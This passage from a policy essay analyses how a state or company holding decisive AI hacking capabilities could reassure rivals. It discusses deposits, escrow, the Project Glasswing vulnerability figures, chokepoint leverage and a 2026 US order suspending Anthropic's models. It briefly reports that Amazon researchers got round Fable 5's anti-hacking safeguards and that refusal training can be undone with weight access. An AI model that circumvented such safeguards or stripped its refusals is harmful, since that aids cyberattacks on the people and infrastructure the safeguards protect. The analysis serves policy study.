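Reducible costs avoid part of this problem because the holder hands over something valuable in advance. In the example, a deposit of 80 would be just enough, since the aggressive holder would lose 80 in money and 20 in reputation to gain 100. The restrained holder would get its deposit back. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising kinds of signal, though states have little experience of using it to show restraint. The power shift could also make the deposit too small. If the gain from breaking the promise rose from 100 to 300, the deposit would have to rise from 80 to 280.

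### Removing the option

Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. If a rival were sure such a guarantee worked, the size of the gain would no longer matter. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lacked the dangerous capabilities, or would refuse to use them even when their operators asked.

Either guarantee would be hard to provide. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse such requests reliably, and someone with access to the weights can easily undo the training that makes a model refuse. A rival would have to check every powerful system it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. Even a model that refused to attack anyone could help invent a technology that people then used for an attack.

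The guarantee would also have to survive each new generation of AI. A model asked to help build its successor would have to refuse unless the successor carried the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because developers must be able to correct mistakes in a model's goals, and the same technique could lock in malicious goals.

The holder of the narrow monopoly also could not offer the first kind of guarantee, because it exists to keep the dangerous capabilities. It could offer only the second kind, and would have to make its model refuse to carry out attacks while still searching for software flaws every day.

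### What Patell and Guest propose

Most of the proposed near-term measures would add small deterrents to breaking a promise, in the hope that several together might be enough. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how a developer wants its AI to behave. Governments could then require audits if anyone removed this provision and limit access to models that lacked it. Another is to build limits into AI chips so that the systems running on them cannot have certain capabilities, but the necessary hardware may take several years to develop.

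They would also appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint, and keep up regular diplomacy. Diplomatic assurances alone prove little, but frequent meetings give a rival repeated chances to notice whether American aims are changing, which helps with the type-shift problem.

Other measures would involve Congress in any decision to attack. Patell and Guest suggest consultation before the use of force against a foreign state and tighter rules on reporting covert action. They note that AI could easily make such a law useless. A 2014 bill, for example, would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. A surprise attack using AI might involve no soldiers and end within an hour, so the bill would not have covered it.

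Another proposal is to let more members of Congress know about secret weapons programmes that use AI. But new rules for AI weapons could backfire by convincing a rival that such weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals would impose larger costs. Under an escrow arrangement, an independent party would hold American assets and return them only if the United States kept its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing large numbers of AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. Americans could use the chips remotely as long as the promise held, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke it.

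A United States that AI had made enormously rich might not care about losing the chips. Patell and Guest suggest that it could instead deposit things AI would not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. A more serious problem is that a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be able to take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack, so the United States would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time to recover it.

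They also discuss weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, and a system that would automatically cut the power to important American data centres after an American first strike. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. Otherwise, an enemy could shut down the data centres by faking an American attack.

These proposals mostly assume one state making promises to others. An international project could apply the escrow idea more easily, because it could put its data centres in several founding countries from the start. Each host would hold part of the others' deposit, but countries that hosted no data centres would still hold none.

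### When partial reassurance is enough

A measure can help without removing every doubt. A rival may be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use that advantage to trample others. Patell and Guest argue that a modest increase in trust could be enough to prevent a war in this more realistic situation.

Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and misuse it. The rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would misuse it. The overall risk is 12 per cent (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the rival attacks. If American promises reduced the chance of misuse to 30 per cent, the overall risk would fall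 to 9 per cent and the rival would wait. But if the rival were certain that the United States would get the advantage, the same promises would reduce the overall risk only from 40 to 30 per cent, and the rival would still attack.

A rival may need to trust the holder's promises only for as long as it expects to take to catch up, say, five years. If a permanent ban on rival projects kept it from catching up, as a narrow monopoly's might, it would have to trust them indefinitely.

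Patell and Guest's argument gives the United States a reason to reassure China or Russia, because either could start a terrible war. It gives a holder much less reason to reassure a small state that could not attack it. Small states might benefit from measures meant for the great powers, such as chips that prevent any attack. But a deposit held by China would protect them only if China chose to treat an attack on them as a broken promise.

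### How doubt can strengthen a threat

Patell and Guest study promises and do not draw out what their argument implies for threats. A target that doubts a promise not to attack must think an attack is possible, so its doubt can strengthen a threat. Patell and Guest do note that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could make credible threats while giving up almost nothing, because it would run so little risk in carrying them out.

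The target state in the earlier example would lose 10 units by complying and would accept a loss of up to 29 to avoid a threat it believed. If a charter forbade the attack and the state were certain that the holder would obey it, the threat would have no effect. But the state would give in if it thought the charter had more than about a 34 per cent chance (10/29) of failing. It would have this reason to give in even if the holder intended to obey the charter and no court would find that the holder had broken any rule against attacks.

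Doubt that the charter will restrain the holder strengthens the holder's threat only if the target expects to be safer by complying. A state that thought an attack was just as likely after complying would refuse, no matter how little it trusted the charter.

How much the holder stands to gain also matters, and the defenders have a better case than Patell and Guest's hardest scenario suggests. Patell and Guest struggle to find a penalty large enough to outweigh control of the world, but a tariff is worth far less. If winning a trade dispute would bring the holder 5 units, a deposit of 10 that it would lose by attacking could be enough to stop it from attacking over trade, even though the same deposit would be far too small to prevent an attempt at world domination. The deposit would have to be larger if attacking one state would frighten many others into complying, and its keeper would have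 to be willing to confiscate it over a dispute in which the keeper had no stake.

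## Distributed defences and how far they reduce leverage

The defenders' second reply is that distributed defences make the critics' NO ESCAPE premise false. This reply is appealing because a target that could survive an attack with little harm would not need to trust the holder's promises, or rely on anyone to punish the holder for breaking them.

### Four kinds of defence

A defender can remove the weakness, block the attack, limit the damage or recover quickly.

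| Kind of defence | Against hacking | Against a pathogen | What it mainly lowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the weakness | repairing the flaw | vaccinating people in advance | chance of harm |
| Blocking the attack | requiring a second login check, spotting intruders | masks, cleaner air | chance of harm |
| Limiting the damage | dividing a network into separate parts | isolating and treating the first cases | size of harm |
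| Recovering fast | restoring files from backups | bringing in spare staff to keep services running | size of harm, by shortening it |

The H in the compliance condition is the expected harm from an attack, H = s × D, where s is the chance that the attack succeeds and D is the damage if it does. Halving either s or D halves the expected harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several ways to measure the balance between attack and defence, including damage, vulnerability and coercion. These measures can differ, since a country that suffers many break-ins but recovers from each within an hour is vulnerable yet hard to coerce.

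Recovery does not help against stolen secrets, because restoring a minister's files from a backup doesn't stop the holder from publishing the copy it stole.

### Project Glasswing's record

The largest test of removing weaknesses is Project Glasswing, the programme behind Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

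Repairs came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted figures for the same day: Anthropic had privately reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of those flaws.

Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, and that some had probably made repairs without announcing them. But it admitted that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

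In September, Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its ledger, a public list of individual findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* reported that only 2,736 of 26,153 findings had reached the ledger, which marked 202 as fixed, while the dashboard counted 421 fixed. Delay may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger shows a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends.

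The gap had widened by 2 November, the date of the latest figures from Anthropic (2026). The ledger counts for that date come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found in open-source scans | Entries in the ledger | Marked fixed in the ledger | Patched, according to the dashboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
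| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,611 | – | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 | 629 |

By November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for about 12 per cent of them, up from 6 per cent in May. Between those dates it reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace they would need nearly four years to repair the flaws already reported. This estimate is rough, partly because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals.

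These counts exclude most of the repairs that Glasswing partners made to their own software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. It did not give a total for the flaws that partners had fixed. Companies can act faster on code they own. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, its customers used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

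Other omissions make the record look better than it is. A patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it. The 37,966 findings also include mistakes and trivial bugs. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and maintainers, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that severe. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports that Anthropic had sent without human review. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

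VulnCheck reports that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But criminals may have easier methods, and someone with exclusive control of such capabilities would be more likely to use unpublished flaws.

The backlog of unreported flaws resembles the private stock that critics fear. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic's figures show that only 1,862 were reported to maintainers after such a review. Some of the remaining 4,147 duplicate known flaws or are flaws that maintainers would not bother to fix. But Anthropic acknowledges that it has left many confirmed flaws unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. A charter that required a holder to report every flaw within 30 days would therefore also have to fund enough people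 to check the findings and make the repairs.

### Why fixing most flaws may not be enough

Suppose the holder knows 20 flaws, any one of which would let it into a ministry's network. If the ministry has a 90 per cent chance of fixing each flaw, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one remains, as in the earlier example. If it has a 99 per cent chance of fixing each, this falls to 18 per cent (1 − 0.99^20), so most of the benefit comes from fixing the last few flaws.

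Suppose backups and separate networks cut the damage of a successful attack from 100 to 20 without making a break-in less likely. The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which q1 is 0.30, q0 is 0.01 and the target would lose 10 by complying.

| Defences | Chance that the holder gets in | Damage if it does | Worth of the threat | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 per cent chance of fixing each flaw | 88 per cent | 100 | 25.5 | yields |
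| 99 per cent chance of fixing each flaw | 18 per cent | 100 | 5.3 | refuses |
| 90 per cent, plus backups and separate networks | 88 per cent | 20 | 5.1 | refuses |
| 99 per cent, plus backups and separate networks | 18 per cent | 20 | 1.1 | refuses |

In this example, backups and separate networks protect the ministry about as well as fixing nearly every flaw, and they would hold up better if the holder found more flaws. With 200 flaws instead of 20, a 99 per cent chance of fixing each would leave an 87 per cent chance that at least one remained, but a good backup would work just as well as before.

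Backups can fail too, especially if they share a network with the files they protect or if nobody has practised restoring them. If they had a 30 per cent chance of failing, and failure meant the full damage of 100, the average damage in the third row would rise from 20 to 44. The threat would then be worth about 11, and the ministry would yield.

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises an argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe that as both sides invest more, attackers benefit first and defenders benefit later. At first, attackers mostly find flaws that defenders have missed. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender that invests enough can eventually find almost all of them.

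The same 20 flaws illustrate this, assuming each side's discoveries are independent and the defender fixes whatever it finds. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the holder has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one that the defender has missed. If each side has a 50 per cent chance per flaw, the holder's chance of finding such a flaw rises to over 99 per cent. It falls back to 18 per cent if each side has a 99 per cent chance per flaw.

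The defender's eventual advantage depends on having tools about as good as the holder's. If the holder finds 99 per cent of flaws and the defender finds half, the holder is almost certain to have a flaw it can use. Murphy and Stone also point out that real systems keep changing, and that new code, or even a repair, can add flaws.

### Organisations that fix flaws slowly

Many organisations could not keep up even if somebody gave them every patch. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication.

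Large companies can have the same trouble. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million Americans.

WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The National Security Agency had known about the flaw for years and warned Microsoft only after hackers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it. The attack did more than $4 billion of damage but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom.

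AI could make slow patching more dangerous. A published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them turn that into a working attack before slower organisations install it. Murphy and Stone also argue that many small organisations have escaped attack only because skilled criminals were scarce, and that AI will remove this protection by making attacks cheap.

Distributed defences can leave gaps that matter to a whole country. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has an independent 95 per cent chance of having fixed a certain flaw. The chance that all of them have fixed it is only about 0.6 per cent, so the holder could almost certainly attack at least one, though on average it could attack only five. If all 100 bought their records system from one supplier that had missed the flaw, the holder could attack every one of them. Using different suppliers would reduce the risk of such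 a disaster but give the country more software to maintain.

Even a severe attack may not make a government comply. In 2022, a ransomware attack led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, but the government refused to pay. The attackers wanted only money, so this is some evidence that a badly defended government can still resist.

New help does not always reach the slowest organisations. In October 2026 Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans, with its models' findings sent directly to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) presents the service as a response to the shortage of people to check findings. But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

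### Defences against a new pathogen

Scientists published the covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first mRNA vaccine against it almost eleven months later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days in a future pandemic.

Even a vaccine developed in 100 days may come too late without early detection. If nothing else slowed it, an outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time. If doctors recognised it at 10 cases, it would reach about 200,000 cases before the vaccine was ready, but if they recognised it at 10,000, it would reach about 200 million. Testing sewage and air travellers can reveal outbreaks earlier, but routine tests mostly look for known germs. Laboratories may have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample to find an engineered one,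 which costs more.

Vaccines also reached people unevenly. By the end of 2021 about three quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose of a covid vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries. That spring India had restricted exports of a vaccine that poorer countries were counting on, because it needed the doses at home. Immunity is widely distributed once people are vaccinated, but until then they depend on a few factories for doses. Funding can be concentrated too. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

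Masks and cleaner air can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber in Leeds, lamps emitting far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, reduced live bacteria in the air by about 98 per cent. Results in ordinary buildings are less impressive. In a later trial in four Australian care homes, residents had about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections when ultraviolet air-cleaning devices were on, a difference that could be due to chance. People in care homes also infect one another in places the devices do not cover, and few buildings have such equipment.

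These defences can protect people who don't have them. If each infected person would normally infect three others, cutting transmission by half would leave an average of 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. Cutting it by 70 per cent would leave 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink, even in buildings without clean air. Patching one hospital's software does much less to protect hospitals that haven't patched theirs.

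Clean air and masks would matter most against a holder that had vaccinated its own people and offered other states the vaccine if they complied. These defences could slow the outbreak while a threatened state developed its own vaccine. But that state would also need a factory to make the vaccine, and many small states don't have a suitable one.

### What could count as a defence against self-improving AI

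Outsiders can use defences such as patches and vaccines only against what AI research produces, not against the research itself, and they often do not know in advance what it will produce.

The charter would rule out the most obvious protection, which is for someone other than the holder to have an AI of similar ability. Such an AI could look for the same flaws and recognise new kinds of attack.

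Outsiders could instead build defences that work however clever the attacker is. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will never do certain things, which is called formal verification. Murphy and Stone report arguments that AI will make formal verification possible for all software, and think that may be true for some well-equipped companies. A better AI cannot make a correct proof wrong, but the proof covers only what its writers specified, so an attacker might still bribe an administrator or exploit a fault in the chip that runs the program.

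Simple physical defences may stay effective longest. A water company can install valves that staff turn by hand, and a hospital can keep paper copies of essential records, without having to guess what form a future cyberattack will take. But these measures won't stop a fleet of drones, and they slow everyday work.

Even good defences would need regular renewal. Suppose each new generation of the holder's AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a way round a country's defences. After five generations, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8^5). If automated research produced a new generation every few months, the country might have to rebuild its defences in less time than it takes to build a factory.

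### Defences that depend on the holder

Nobody can recall a patch once users have installed it, which is one answer to the objection that outsiders who need the holder's tools to find their own flaws depend on its goodwill for their safety. Mozilla's 271 repairs will not disappear if Anthropic stops helping, and a vaccinated person does not lose immunity if the supplier becomes hostile.

The defenders are right about flaws already fixed, but new ones keep appearing. Suppose a bank's new software adds five serious flaws a month. The bank finds and fixes 90 per cent of them with the holder's model, but only half with its own tools. A year after losing the holder's help, it would have about 30 unfixed flaws from that year instead of six. Because these flaws build up gradually, the bank would have some time to find another supplier, unless the charter had banned other suppliers.

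The holder could also keep some discoveries to itself. If it found 1,000 flaws and reported 980, its users might install every patch and feel safe, but the holder would still have 20 ways in.

Anthropic's ledger offers a partial check. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a code calculated from the details. Once it reveals those details, anyone can confirm that they match the code. A match shows that Anthropic has not changed the entry, but not that it has listed every flaw it knows about. Independent researchers offer another check, because they can find flaws that the holder left out. Garrity counted 18 flaws in the ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

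A holder also decides how much of its capability defenders may use. SecurityWeek reports that one of Anthropic's products uses a Mythos model to scan a customer's code and returns findings without giving the customer the model. This makes misuse harder, but customers cannot continue these searches without Anthropic. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for approved security teams. In a test of its Opus 5.5 model, the safeguards at the most restricted level blocked 46 of 50 tasks, while those at the next level blocked none.

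The holder's contracts could weaken defences as well. In May 2026 the American congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). If partners could not share such warnings, every organisation would have to wait for the holder to tell it about dangers others already knew of.

For now, defenders have other sources of help. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in 2025 Google's AI system Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the SQLite database, previously known only to attackers, in time for it to be fixed. A US government competition that ended the same year produced several systems that could find and patch flaws on their own.

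A monopoly on hacking would threaten this variety, because enforcing it would also mean restricting tools for finding flaws. The founders could let outsiders keep weaker tools. But if those tools found and fixed 90 per cent of flaws and the holder's found 99 per cent, the holder would still have about an 88 per cent chance of being able to use at least one of the 20 flaws. Giving outsiders tools as good as the holder's would solve this problem by ending the monopoly. If the founders refused, targets would have to rely more on backups, separate networks and manual controls, which they can run without the holder's help but must pay for before an attack.

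## Leverage from granting and refusing access

A hospital that relies on the holder's model to find flaws in its software has reason to please the holder even if it never fears an attack, because the holder decides who can use the model and could withdraw the hospital's access. The holder loses little by refusing service, and refusal is usually legal and rarely hurts anyone immediately, so a target will find a threat to refuse service more believable than a threat to wreck its computers.

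### Cutting off and watching

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). A bank that wants to send payment instructions joins the service that most other banks already use, which makes that service more attractive to the next bank. Eventually most traffic runs through a few hubs that are hard to avoid. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

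Woodward and Rogoyski apply this account to advanced AI, where the hubs are a handful of products and the cloud services that run them. Those hubs grew because customers chose them, whereas a narrow monopoly would create a hub by law.

Monitoring how customers use a model gets less attention than cutting off their access, but it may matter as much. A company that runs a model on its own machines can see what customers ask it to do. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company kept data from users of its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, which is a reasonable precaution. But if a defence ministry had only one good tool for finding flaws, and the holder ran it, the holder would learn from every scan where the ministry was weak. The logs that founders would need to police the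 holder would contain the same information.

### SWIFT, GPS, Starlink and ICANN

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages that tell banks whom to pay. Its member banks own it, and it presents itself as politically neutral. In March 2012 it disconnected about 30 Iranian banks after the European Union prohibited it from serving them. In March 2022, after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, another EU regulation made it disconnect seven Russian banks, and more Russian banks were disconnected later.

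The United States has also used SWIFT for surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury used subpoenas to obtain transfer records from SWIFT's American data centre. The public learned of this only in 2006.

Disconnecting banks from SWIFT had mixed results. Iran regained access under the 2015 nuclear agreement, so the prospect of reconnection probably helped persuade it to agree, along with relief from an oil embargo and other sanctions. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine after several of its banks were disconnected. Refusing service can also harm the side that refuses. The EU at first left Gazprombank connected because European countries still needed to pay for Russian gas.

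In 2018 SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, this time under American pressure and against the EU's wishes. The United States could threaten sanctions against the people and banks that ran SWIFT, so it did not need authority over the Belgian cooperative.

The US government owns GPS, the satellite navigation system, and in 1983 it promised the world free civilian use. Until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal this way. By then Europe was building Galileo, China was building BeiDou and Russia was reviving GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and argue that the possibility of denial alone justified it. Russia and China would probably have wanted their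 own systems for their weapons anyway. Galileo is better evidence that the possibility of denial motivated the spending, because Europe was a US ally.

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine's army soon after the 2022 invasion. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian drone boats approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on. Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate case, in which Musk ordered a shutdown around Kherson and elsewhere during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. SpaceX called that report inaccurate. Even if only Musk's own account of Crimea is true, one businessman decided whether a Ukrainian attack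 could go ahead. He also said he would have turned the service on if the American president had ordered it.

In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing it for a deal on its minerals. Musk said this was false. If Reuters was right, this case supports BREADTH better than the others here, because Ukraine's minerals have nothing to do with satellite internet.

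ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the internet's system of names, including national endings such as .ru. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's endings. ICANN's chief executive refused two days later, saying that its mission did not include punishing countries or restricting their access to the internet.

| Holder | Rule or promise | What happened | Who could give it orders |
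| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWIFT | political neutrality | disconnected Iranian and Russian banks | the EU and Belgium, with American pressure on its members |
| GPS | free civilian use | less accurate civilian signal until 2000 | the US government, as owner |
| Starlink, 2022 | no charter limiting where the owner could refuse service | refused coverage near Crimea, and reportedly cut it elsewhere | Musk, and the US government if it chose to |
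| ICANN | a technical mission without sanctions | refused to cut off Russia | the US government and courts, which did not order it to |

ICANN followed its rules and refused Ukraine, which had no legal power over it, while SWIFT abandoned its neutrality as soon as the EU ordered it to. The United States could have put far more pressure on ICANN than Ukraine could, because ICANN remained subject to American law even after Washington gave up the contract under which it supervised ICANN's central task in 2016. American courts had already faced a similar demand from victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran and wanted control of its .ir domain. The US government supported ICANN, and an appeals court rejected the victims' claim in 2016, partly to protect other internet users.

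ICANN also had less power to abuse than SWIFT. Network operators worldwide choose to follow its list of names, and many might have stopped if it had taken sides. If Washington had ordered it to delete .ru, ICANN might well have obeyed, and the main obstacle might have been operators who ignored the change.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing before release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*,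 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios.

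By Anthropic's account, the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees, could use either model, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

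The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the government had warned Anthropic about the flaw and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Anthropic said it had received no technical details and that the technique was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in that code.

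The letter also cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in China or Russia would obtain the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic heads to Washington for crisis talks*, Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the flaw.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If Anthropic spent the morning arguing that the finding was trivial, officials could fairly have taken that as a refusal, even if they had never shown Anthropic the evidence. On the technical question, Anthropic has published more to support its side. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable produced only one working exploit in Amazon's tests, and that every other model Anthropic tried, including older and cheaper ones, could produce it too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had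 overreacted, though she got the report from Anthropic.

### The legal basis and the way back

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, but had never used one to exclude every foreigner.

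Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground does not easily explain why Canadians were excluded.

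The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the government's legal framework plausible on its face. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

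On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

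Allied governments lost access without provoking it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

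President Macron raised the matter at the G7 summit on 17 June. He welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist" (SecurityWeek, *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*). He also promised more money for French AI as insurance. The leaders pledged closer coordination, and Macron expected wider access within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

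### The company as a target

Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Yet within about nine hours of the first ultimatum, the company could no longer decide who could use the model. Its offices, staff and money were subject to American law, so NO ESCAPE plainly did not hold for the American government.

The government coerced Anthropic by setting a deadline, stating a demand and threatening penalties, and Anthropic disabled models it wanted to keep selling. It later promised officials early access to new models, dedicated staff and a large allocation of computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic had its own reasons to offer it. But Bove points out that the company was preparing to go public, which would be harder while the government might switch off its models at any time.

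The order may also have influenced companies that received no letter. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." On 26 June OpenAI gave its newest models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It also agreed to let the administration screen users (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI called this a short-term step.

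Evidence that the government used this power for unrelated purposes is weaker. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to an analysis published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, the administration increases the pressure each time Anthropic declines a request. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. However, the commitments Anthropic announced when its models returned all concern security and testing, and none removes the company's limits on surveillance or weapons.

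The case therefore helps defenders if the holder is a company under a strong government, but not if the holder is that government, because no foreign ministry could have sent Lutnick a letter with a 90-minute deadline. An international body would be somewhere in between. A treaty could protect it from its host country's courts, as one protects the United Nations in New York, but if all the data centres were in the host country, the host could still cut off their electricity.

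### Choosing who gets protection first

Two months before the order, when Anthropic itself still chose who could use the first Mythos model, Schneier and Lie had objected to that arrangement too. They wrote in their essay on Schneier on Security that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first, and that people with no say in the decision would suffer if the company overlooked a flaw in the software of a hospital or power grid.

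They did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and thought it sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software. But about 50 companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. They wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, paid access for academic and civil-society researchers, and broader access for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial controls.

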